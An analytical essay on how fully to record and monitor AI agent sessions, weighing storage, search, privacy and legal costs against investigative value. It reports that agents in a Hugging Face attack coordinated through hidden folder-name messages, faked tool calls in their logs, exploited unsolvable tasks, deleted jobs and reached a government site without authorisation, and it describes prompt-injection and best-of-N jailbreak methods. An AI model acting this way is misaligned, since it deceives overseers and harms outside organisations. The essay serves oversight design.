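Investigators can sometimes recover an unrecorded fact from other evidence, so the premise as stated is too strong. The transcripts METR received had no timestamps for individual actions, so its investigators estimated the times from other clues and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Hugging Face's records filled gaps in OpenAI's. An organisation might reasonably leave out a fact that two other systems already record.

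An agent's reasoning is much harder to recover. Nobody else has a copy, and rerunning the model requires the text that was in the agent's context and produces a new chain of thought, which may differ from the original. So the premise is most persuasive for the content of a session, which selective schemes tend to drop first because it is bulky and sensitive.

An organisation can also try to record everything and still end up with gaps. Many of METR's transcripts lacked short stretches of activity, often because a reset of the agent's working environment had wiped them. METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A complete log is also much less useful if agents can alter it. About 7% of METR's transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious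 tests, though its investigators accept that they could have missed subtler ones.

Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The monitoring still doesn't cover all internal use, so another session like the one that deleted the jobs could still happen.

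### Harms spread over many sessions

METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that it was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, and many wrote this in their reasoning. A monitor reading one transcript at a time could have raised the alarm. The transcripts therefore don't really support Arora's claim to The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger was visible only in the group. The incident is weaker evidence for this premise than it first appears, at least for detection.

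Investigators needed transcripts from many sessions to understand how the attack worked. METR's team traced messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received an assignment that led back to a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries. An agent's transcript might show a request from a peer, but it wouldn't show that the peer was passing on another agent's plan.

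OpenAI learned something about the cause of the attack by bringing in uneventful runs as well. The test that the agents were taking had 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

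(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents given apparently impossible tasks had looked for other ways to succeed. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. Investigators might not have arrived at this remedy from the attackers' transcripts alone.

OpenAI takes a similar view of human misuse. In a report on threats to its products, quoted by Gizmodo, the company says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Someone planning a cyberattack may ask a dozen questions that each have an innocent use.

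The invented company can show what happens to such patterns when an organisation saves only some of its sessions. Suppose that the day's 10 bad sessions each send 20 customer records to the same outside address, and that staff send batches of 20 often enough for none of them to look odd. If the company keeps a random 10% of its sessions, the chance that it keeps at least two of these is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

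Three times out of four, an investigator would not have two sessions to compare. If the system recorded every session, she could sort them by destination and see all 10 together.

However, she wouldn't need the full transcripts to do that. The time, destination and number of records for each session would be enough, and they might take up 100 bytes instead of 200 kilobytes. OpenAI's comparison of solved and unsolved tasks likewise depended on results and didn't require reading the earlier attempts. The premise therefore supports recording every session much better than it supports keeping the full text of each one. An organisation could keep a brief record of every session and save the full text of only some.

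It is hard to decide what the thin record should include. On the July message board, the agents used folder names as messages, so a log that kept the full address of every request to the package store would have preserved their conversation almost by accident. But an engineer with no reason to expect messages in folder names could easily have reduced each entry to "package store, succeeded", which would have lost the whole conversation.

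### What it costs to store and to search

Plain text is cheap to store. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the invented company would pay about $1,750 to keep one year's transcripts, 7.3 terabytes, for another year. Suppose it expects one $1 million incident every ten years, and that full transcripts would cut that cost by a tenth by helping it find the cause and warn the right people. The transcripts would then save an average of $10,000 a year, nearly six times what they cost to store.

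Recording everything can save only a modest fraction of the cost of an incident, because records don't prevent incidents by themselves. OpenAI had transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and suffered the attack anyway. The fair comparison for the price of a hard drive is the extra cost of not being able to explain what happened. Comparing it with the whole cost of an incident, as the premise seems to invite, would be misleading.

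A more damaging objection is that the premise covers only the cost of keeping records, and searching them costs far more. The press has widely reported that OpenAI's current review of 50 petabytes costs more than $500,000 a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) attributes the figure to OpenAI, via a Guardian report of October 3, so it is the company's own account of its spending. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 50 petabytes would cost about $33,000 a day. On these numbers, OpenAI is spending at least 15 times as much to search the data as it would to store it.

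The final cost depends on how long the review lasts. The Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad reports in *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* that OpenAI has said the full investigation could take several months, and that the company intends to add computing power as it refines the process. At the reported rate, a 100-day review would cost $50 million, or $1,000 per terabyte. OpenAI is looking for cases in which models reached or altered websites, or handled passwords and other credentials.

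OpenAI's earlier search of its records for the Hugging Face investigation was also expensive. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had used AI agents to examine more than 7 billion logs, which took "millions and millions" of hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Based on OpenAI's internal computing costs, Fortune estimated that the search cost about $4 million if it used older Nvidia chips and closer to $15 million if it used newer ones. A member of the public would have paid far more. METR's much smaller investigation used roughly $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

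Monitoring transcripts would also cost the invented company far more than storing them. Its agents produce 1.825 trillion tokens a year. If a cheap monitor costs 10 cents per million tokens, one pass over a year's transcripts would cost $182,500, about a hundred times the annual storage bill. A more capable monitor, or a second pass after investigators had learned what to look for, would add to that.

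Supporters of broad recording can answer that an organisation doesn't have to search everything it stores. It pays a small amount for storage every month, and a large amount for searching only when it has reason to search. It may also be able to narrow the search, as OpenAI did when it used a short piece of text to pick out 1,196 transcripts for METR. This is a reasonable answer, but it works only if the organisation has a clue to search for. In its current review, OpenAI is looking for incidents it doesn't yet know about, so it can't narrow the search this way.

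That review has also shown the benefit of keeping records for longer than seemed necessary. On September 29, OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires without authorisation in June, at least 91 days earlier. It informed the state government and Australia's cyber intelligence agency after a 48-hour review. An organisation that deleted its operational logs after 30 to 90 days, as AWS suggests, might no longer have had any record of the access. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its agents, though it stresses that a notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent broke into a system or reached private information.

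An organisation could avoid much of this delay by scanning sessions as they happen. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls this a severe efficiency tax on research. But a monitor has to process the same text whenever the scan happens, so postponing it saves money only if the organisation never scans most of its records, and those records will be the least useful to it. The low price of storage justifies keeping text that might matter later, but it is a poor reason to delay scanning it.

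Broad records also create a privacy risk because they gather private and confidential text in one place. OpenAI has described a partial solution for its business customers, called Private Safety Processing. An automated system reviews the content in encrypted storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's staff can't read it. The customer receives the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only their category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. To find out why an agent acted as it did, an OpenAI investigator would still have to ask the customer for the transcript.

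## The case for recording selectively

An organisation that records selectively decides in advance what its records are for and leaves out whatever doesn't serve those purposes. Supporters generally accept that text is cheap to store, but they object that software has to process a stored transcript, security staff have to guard it, and the people whose words are in it may behave differently because it exists. They also argue that organisations rarely use data they kept without a purpose, and that extra data can overwhelm the people who read the records.

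### Processing costs and unused records

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, retaining and processing the records would become impractically expensive. Other companies would also hold some of the data, so the bank might not be able to assemble a full record even if it were willing to pay.

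Advocates of selective recording cite Anthropic's finding that classifiers checking a model's output in real time can add over 20% to the cost of running the model. That figure is for processing. They give no figure for storage, which costs the bank in the invented example very little, so the bank could store everything and process only part of it.

That is a good reply, but some burdens grow with the amount of data stored, even if no monitor scans it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a client can ask for a copy of her personal data. The bank then has to find her data in its transcripts and remove other people's details before sending anything. If she appears in 40 sessions as long as the invented company's, an employee would need 100 hours to read them all.

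Organisations rarely use what they keep, but this proves little, because they keep many records as insurance. Anthropic had no plan to reread its contractors' 133 million exchanges. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the setting that turned off the bioweapon classifiers also turned off the log of what they flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the transcripts. Apart from authorised attempts to provoke bad behaviour, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the company had followed a reasonable selective policy and kept only the classifiers' flags, it would have had nothing to check.

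### Confidentiality, theft and trust

Transcripts contain whatever people type and whatever tools return, including customer records, legal advice and passwords. Companies often make promises to their clients about this material. In September 2025, OneShield, which sells software to insurers, announced an agreement under which Anthropic would not store anything processed through its AI platform. If Anthropic changed those terms, OneShield would have to change what it told insurers.

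A large store is also worth stealing. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invented company's sessions contains a working password. The store would then gain 100 passwords a day, so it would hold 3,000 after 30 days and 36,500 after a year. A thief who copied the store could use any passwords that still worked.

Courts can also demand stored data and override a company's plans to delete it. In a copyright case, The New York Times and other plaintiffs asked a court to make OpenAI retain all user content indefinitely. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that the court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. The order didn't affect business customers whose data OpenAI never stored. According to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, the obligation ended on October 9, 2025, with some exceptions.

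The strongest argument for keeping records despite the risk of theft is that they also help to catch thieves. A criminal with a stolen access key may send requests that each look ordinary. Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against its customers' own systems, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. A company that deletes all its records immediately leaves nothing to steal, but it also loses the ability to detect such attacks. This justifies keeping enough recent activity to compare, but it doesn't require keeping passwords, because a log can record that an agent used a certain credential without including the credential itself.

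Some evidence suggests that people change their behaviour when they think someone is recording them. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped after the June 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Recording can also deter organisations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's private questions.

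An organisation that wants to record its agents and has little interest in its employees could keep the agent's tool calls and discard the employee's side of the conversation, but investigators often need the employee's instructions to judge whether the agent exceeded them. In the medical-spending session, the employee asked for "published figures", which makes the break-in look much worse than if the employee had asked the agent to test the website's security.

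### Tiering records by risk

Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies choose a useful level of detail for their logs rather than record every reasoning step and tool call. They also want companies to monitor high-stakes deployments more heavily, so an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications would get more monitoring than one that summarises meeting notes. They think companies now base these choices on engineering budgets.

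The loan agent needs a detailed record because an applicant it wrongly marks as a risk may lose a home and never learn why. The bank has to know which documents the agent consulted, which version of the lending rules it applied, what each tool returned and who approved the result. Srikumar and Nguyen note that a reviewer must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one. The reviewer can do that only by comparing applicants, so the bank needs records of approvals as well as refusals. It should probably keep the agent's reasoning too, in case the agent mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood. The record for this agent should therefore include nearly every reasoning step and tool call.

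The meeting agent reads a recording and writes a page, which attendees can correct. A short record of the meeting's identifier, the model version, the tools used and the recipients would be enough to answer most later questions. A full transcript would copy the meeting into the log, perhaps including discussion of planned layoffs or an employee's illness. Tiering works well here because the full record would be very sensitive and not very useful.

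Recording selectively wouldn't save much on storage, though. If 80,000 of the invented company's 100,000 daily sessions are meeting summaries, keeping only short records of them would save about $1,400 of the $1,750 annual storage bill. If the company also stopped scanning them with its cheap monitor, it would save $146,000 of the $182,500 it would otherwise spend on scanning. Most of the savings from tiering therefore come from scanning less, which a company can do while still recording everything.

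Now suppose the company lets the meeting agent email action points, look up customers and remember past meetings. In work for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Srikumar and her co-authors distinguish constrained agents, which use predefined tools and have no lasting memory, from unconstrained agents, which choose and combine tools and remember earlier sessions. They expect failures to become more subtle, or to cascade, as agents gain such abilities. The meeting agent is now much closer to the unconstrained kind, but its name and main job haven't changed, so the company could easily leave it in the low tier.

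Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by emailing instructions to the agent, without the user clicking on anything. The meeting agent could now be open to a similar attack. On Monday, before it has its new email tool, it might read a shared document with a hidden instruction to send customer details to an outside address, and save the instruction in its memory. On Thursday, with the tool installed, it could send the email. Even if the company moved the agent to the high tier on Wednesday, the log would show only that the instruction came from memory, because the company didn't keep the Monday transcript that would identify the document.

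A company can reduce this risk by letting the harness set the tier at the start of each session, based on the tools and memory the agent has then. It can also keep full transcripts from every tier for a short time, so that they are still available a few days later. These measures matter because agents' tools are changing quickly. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, tools that act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

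Anthropic's experience shows that a company can badly misjudge its tiers. Its monitors scanned 25% of important tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of the traffic in which its cyber incidents took place. The Next Web also quotes Anthropic's admission that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A few contractors exploited a flaw in those platforms to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

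Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies can't rely only on restricting what agents can do, because "constraints alone assume you can predict failures". Tiering depends on a similar assumption, since a company has to predict which deployments are likely to fail. If it puts an agent in the wrong tier for scanning, it can correct the mistake by scanning the transcripts later, but only if it recorded them.

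### Data minimisation under the GDPR

The law sometimes requires selective recording. Article 5 of the GDPR sets the principles for handling personal data, which means any information about an identifiable living person. An organisation may collect such data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require. Under storage limitation, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require, with exceptions for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics.

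The article doesn't set a fixed retention period or prohibit full transcripts. It requires data to be "adequate", so records can also be too thin, and it requires organisations to protect personal data and to be able to show that they comply. A bank could make a good case for detailed records of its loan agent, and the AI Act's six-month minimum will apply to many such systems. The bank would struggle to justify keeping records of every meeting in case something turned up. "Investigating unauthorised access by agents" is a much more specific purpose, but the bank would still have to explain why a shorter record or an earlier deletion date wouldn't be enough.

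The GDPR still applies to a transcript after names are replaced with codes if someone can still link the codes to people. It stops applying only when the data is anonymous, which is hard to achieve with free text because a phrase like "the only surgeon at the clinic" identifies a person without naming her.

Transcripts also reveal a lot about employees, such as when they work, what they don't know and how often they ask for help. An employer usually can't rely on their consent, because employees can rarely refuse freely, so it generally needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. If it collected the transcripts to investigate agents and then used them to rank staff, it could well breach the rule against reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose.

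In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had monitored an engineer's messages on a work account, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life. Among other faults, the national courts had not established whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. The judgment rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, not the GDPR, but an employer that records AI sessions faces much the same questions about notice, necessity and less intrusive methods.

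### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under zero data retention, a model provider discards each prompt and answer once it has processed the request. Some of Anthropic's business customers had contracts on these terms. On June 9, 2026, the company began requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes the rule as overriding prior zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep their old terms only on older models.

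Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

Customers in regulated industries generally accepted this reasoning but still couldn't use the models. To trust Anthropic with their data, they would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) observes that they didn't object to review itself, only to Anthropic as the reviewer. A bank's own staff, unlike Anthropic's, may be cleared to see its confidential information.

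Anthropic wrote in its August risk report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that its data-logging requirement would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero retention that month in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns without letting OpenAI staff read the content. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

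Anthropic announced a compromise in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and began an early release in late November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans of the data. If it finds a possible problem, the customer receives details of the related transcripts, while Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the data. Anthropic has therefore given up custody without shortening the retention period, so "zero data retention" describes only what Anthropic itself keeps.

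The reason for choosing 30 days is less clear. Anthropic argues that it needs data for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security points out that the company hasn't defended that number. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". That would justify keeping data for a week at least as well as for a month.

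A longer window does force a patient attacker to slow down. Suppose an attack takes 10 evenly spaced requests, and a monitor recognises it once it can see any three together. To avoid detection, the attacker must make sure that three requests in a row span more than the window, so each gap must be longer than half of it. Ten requests have nine gaps:

minimum length of attack = 9 × (window ÷ 2)

The attacker needs just over 4.5 days with a one-day window and 135 days with a 30-day window. This assumes the monitor analyzes the whole window and can link the requests to one attacker. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far back its new system looks at a time, so a customer can't work out how much protection the 30 days provide.

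The public evidence for the rule is thin. All the cases in Anthropic's (2026) report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, to which the 30-day rule doesn't apply. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, but the extra safeguards may have deterred attackers, or the monitoring may have missed them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) highlights one operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This case supports comparing sessions, but it doesn't show that the comparison required a month of records.

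Anthropic also made an exception that weakens its claim that retention is essential. Under *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications until they can move to the new system. These customers are presumably less likely than most to misuse a model, and real-time classifiers still check their requests. But someone could steal their access keys too, and detecting stolen keys is one of Anthropic's main reasons for retaining data.

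### Compromises between keeping everything and keeping nothing

Anthropic's standard policy is to delete conversations after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* gives a maximum of two years for flagged content. If the invented company adopted the same policy and flagged 1% of its sessions, it would hold at most about 600 gigabytes of recent text and 146 gigabytes of flagged text, compared with 14.6 terabytes if it kept everything for two years.

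The weakness is that the company then depends on its monitor. If the monitor misses two of the day's 10 bad sessions, the company deletes their transcripts after 30 days. OpenAI discovered its agents' access to the New South Wales government site after at least 91 days, so under this policy it would have kept the transcripts only if a monitor had flagged them in time. A sensible policy would at least extend each hold to other recent sessions by the same agent or account, because the flagged session may be one step in a longer attack.

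An organisation can also redact text before storing it. Software can replace every address with the word "address", but an investigator then couldn't tell whether the assistant in Xu's example gave a customer her own address or somebody else's. If the software gives each address its own code, the investigator can detect the leak from the mismatched codes without seeing either address. The organisation has to guard the key that links codes to addresses, and the coded data generally remains personal data under the GDPR. The software can also make mistakes. If it misses 1% of the 100 passwords that enter the invented company's store each day, one password is still stored daily, and if it removes something useful, nobody can restore it.

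A company can also keep the full text and restrict who reads it. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it retains under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. In the newer system, where the customer holds the data, no Anthropic employee can read it. Help Net Security notes that the customer must then find its own staff to handle the alerts. This arrangement works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's key, but much less well if the person misusing the model also reviews the alerts.

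Software may still be able to read the text even when human access is restricted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses that the companies' software must decrypt the data to scan it, and criticizes both companies for not having published an independent audit of their designs. OpenAI is testing a stronger approach that, according to Metz, hides prompts and answers from the company even while its technology processes them.

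An organisation that wants to know how people use its systems may not need to read individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for this. A model first extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic. The tool then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. The tool discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another automated check looks for identifying information before analysts see the results. The tool helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

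Researchers have since used the method widely. In 2025, Anthropic used Clio to build its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude at work. The same year, Google researchers proposed Urania, a version with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. Clio's protections had relied on thresholds and on models following instructions, without such a guarantee.

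Aggregate analysis is much better at finding common patterns than rare ones. If the invented company discarded every group with fewer than 50 sessions, its 10 bad sessions a day would never form a visible group of their own, even if all 10 were alike. They would disappear from the results or blend into a larger group with a harmless description. A lower threshold would make them easier to find, but it would also make the people in every other small group easier to identify.

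## What intelligence agencies and security teams found

Companies have recorded AI agents for only a few years, but governments have argued for much longer about whether to collect data broadly or selectively, and independent bodies have examined some of the results. Two especially well-documented cases are the US government's bulk collection of telephone records and its order that civilian agencies keep far more detailed security logs.

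### Telephone records in bulk

From 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls. Each record gave the two phone numbers and the call's time and length, but not its content. The NSA kept the records for five years, so the programme had broad coverage and long retention but almost no depth.

Analysts could search the store only by starting from a "seed", a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism. A search could return the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 75 new contacts, the last step alone would add 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. In 2012, analysts used around 300 seeds.

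The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the programme in January 2014. Its chairman discussed the report before the House Judiciary Committee two weeks later (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The Board had seen classified material, but it could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found that the programme had never directly contributed to the discovery of a previously unknown terrorist plot, according to a quotation on Free Government Information, a website about public access to government documents. The Board recommended that the government end the programme, which it also believed lacked an adequate legal basis.

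The programme arguably helped to identify only one unknown suspect in seven years. He wasn't planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Brand argued that nobody should judge a preventive programme only by whether it has already stopped an attack. She has a point about the arithmetic. If the programme had a one in ten chance each year of proving decisive, the chance of seeing no success in seven years would be:

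0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

An absence of successes is therefore weak evidence against keeping records as insurance against rare disasters. But the rarity of disasters can't explain why the Board also found few smaller benefits, such as new leads on known suspects. The records mostly confirmed what the FBI had learned independently.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one in which phone companies held the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular numbers. The Board's 2020 review found that this version had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it didn't already have, leading to an investigation in one case. The narrower collection was less intrusive, but it didn't make call records much more useful to investigators.

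### Searching the past

In January 2014, President Obama asked whether software could let intelligence agencies collect targeted information instead of collecting in bulk. The National Research Council's response, *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), defined collection as bulk if a significant portion of the data had no connection to current targets. It concluded that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection.

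Suppose an agency learns on Friday that a man it had never heard of is a terrorist. It can start collecting his calls then, but it can find out whom he called in March only if somebody kept those records before he became a target. Space Daily's *Report says no technological replacement exists for bulk data collection* (2015) calls this record of the past a key value of bulk collection.

The committee thought that software could improve targeting, for example by adding new targets quickly so that an agency misses less of their activity. It also proposed using software to control data that an agency has already collected, by isolating the data, restricting analysts' searches, and auditing how they use the results. These controls limit what people read, but the agency still records just as much. The committee didn't judge whether the intelligence value of bulk collection justified the loss of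 privacy.

The committee's conclusion is compatible with the Board's because a record can be impossible to recreate and still add little if someone else has a copy. Phone companies kept call records for their own purposes, and the FBI could obtain them through ordinary legal orders. If the companies had deleted their records every evening, the NSA's store would have been the only source for many past calls, and the Board might well have found more cases in which it mattered. The Board judged how much one store had added to investigations, while the committee asked whether software could answer questions about past events that nobody had recorded.

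### The federal logging mandate

In December 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had got into US government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, in a campaign that had begun in September 2019. In August 2021, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, ordered agencies to keep much more detailed logs. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), usually known as M-21-31, ranked logs from 0 to 3 by how useful they were for detecting threats, with 0 the most useful. An agency reached the basic tier when it kept all the logs at level 0, the intermediate tier when it added levels 1 and 2, and the advanced tier when it added level 3. Agencies had two years to reach the advanced tier.

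This order was meant to put the most important logs first, but level 0 was very broad. It included account and password changes, web browsing, lookups of internet addresses, logins and file access on Windows, Mac and Linux machines, and activity in several commercial clouds. Every component of an agency had to comply before the agency could claim even the basic tier. OMB required agencies to keep nearly all these logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They had to keep full packet capture, a complete copy of network traffic, for only 72 hours.

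The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies when the two years were up. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reported these results:

| Tier in August 2023 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Advanced | 3 |
| Intermediate | 0 |
| Basic | 3 |
| Not effective | 17 |

The bottom row may overstate how far some agencies fell short, because an agency that kept most but not all of the level 0 logs received the same rating as one that kept none. The audit shows that most agencies missed the standard, but not by how much.

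Agencies told GAO that three problems held back their preparations for cyber incidents: too few staff, technical difficulties with logging, and limits on sharing information about threats. GAO's list doesn't show how much each contributed to the missed deadline. The same agencies did better with endpoint detection and response, software that monitors individual computers and reacts to suspicious behaviour. Sixteen of the 23 reported having it on at least 80% of their machines. One possible reason is that this software analyses much of the data automatically, whereas new logs create more work for agencies that were already short of staff.

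GAO concluded that the government's ability to detect and investigate attacks would remain limited until agencies met all the requirements. That is reasonable, but the tier ratings can't show whether agencies with fuller logs caught more attackers. There is much better evidence that the mandate is hard to meet than that it helps.

OMB withdrew the mandate on May 22, 2026. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) says the mandate improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that "the retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" is neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. OMB gave no figures for the cost or for how often anyone had used the older data.

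Under the replacement, agencies must keep logs searchable (immediately usable by security software) for six months and retrievable for a year. An investigator who discovered the SolarWinds campaign in December 2020 with only a year of logs would have had no record of roughly its first three months. The longer retention period in the 2021 rules would have covered the whole campaign.

OMB also rewrote its minimum requirements for log contents, which now largely list what investigators must be able to determine, such as who performed an operation, which actions changed someone's privileges, and the amount and type of data an incident affected. The last of these is close to Janssen's argument that a record should identify the category of data involved.

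The new rules make partial progress visible, but their logging percentages count only equipment in the inventory. At the initial level, an agency must have 70% of a system's equipment in its inventory and usable logs from 50% of that inventory, so it can meet both minimums with usable logs from 35% of the system's equipment. At the advanced level, both minimums are 90%, which gives 81%. An organisation that reports 90% coverage of its AI agents could similarly mislead itself if it has forgotten some of the places where agents run.

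Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, reported in August that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published the guidance that starts the new deadlines. Agencies have 120 days from publication to reach the initial level and 320 to reach the advanced one, so no deadline had passed by early October 2026. GAO's logging recommendations, one for each of 19 agencies, were all still open in May, and its auditors will now have to check them against the new rules.

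### Which logs to analyse first

Security agencies have also published advice on which logs an organisation should send to a SIEM, a central system that combines logs and searches them for signs of attack. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, on the website of Australia's cyber security agency, ranks logs for a typical company network. It advises organisations to adjust the ranking to their own threats and to weigh the visibility each log provides against the cost of maintaining and analysing it. The advice is about which logs to scan, so a company could follow it and still keep its low-priority logs in cheap storage.

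According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that sending everything to one analysis platform becomes costly and brittle as volume rises. It can also damage the evidence if the platform simplifies events on arrival and nobody keeps the originals. CISA wants agencies to start from the questions they will face in an incident. A log that an agency has collected may still be useless for answering them if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only a summary.

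### The unheeded alerts at Target

The US retailer Target was breached in 2013 even though the recording and scanning both worked. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs the attack from public sources, including press reports. Thieves stole a password from a small heating and refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network. They then installed software on Target's tills that copied card details as customers paid.

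Target had recently bought a system to detect malicious software. It raised alerts on November 30, when the attackers installed tools for sending the data out, and again on December 2, the day data began leaving the network. Security specialists in Bangalore saw an alert and notified their colleagues in Minneapolis, who didn't stop the attack. The system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had reportedly turned that function off. The company confirmed the breach only after the Justice Department contacted it on December 12, by which time the thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers.

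Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgment about the alert of June 27, 2026. Alerts like these reach people who have seen many false ones, and both teams had to decide whether this one was different. A larger archive at Target would have helped the investigators in January, but it probably wouldn't have helped the team in Minneapolis. A clearer alert might have helped that team, as might a rule requiring someone to isolate the affected machines before investigating.

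### What carries over to AI agents

The National Research Council's conclusion applies almost unchanged to AI agents. For an AI company, a new target is usually a kind of behaviour nobody had thought to look for, such as the "zz" messages in the Hugging Face attack. Better targeting would have helped only after someone recognised the pattern, and by then the attack was over.

The Board's finding applies less well to AI agents, because it depended on the phone companies keeping their own copies. An agent's developer is more like the phone company, since it often holds the only copy of the agent's reasoning. The telephone case is therefore a fair reason not to pay to duplicate network records that a reliable partner already holds, but it gives a developer little reason to discard the agent's reasoning.

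The phone records also lacked the content that makes transcripts useful. An analyst who sees that two people spoke for four minutes has to guess why, whereas an agent's transcript may give the reason. The poor yield of call records is therefore weak evidence about the yield of full transcripts. But it does suggest that recording only a few identifiers for every agent session, as some have proposed, may produce very little. Full transcripts are also far more intrusive than call records.

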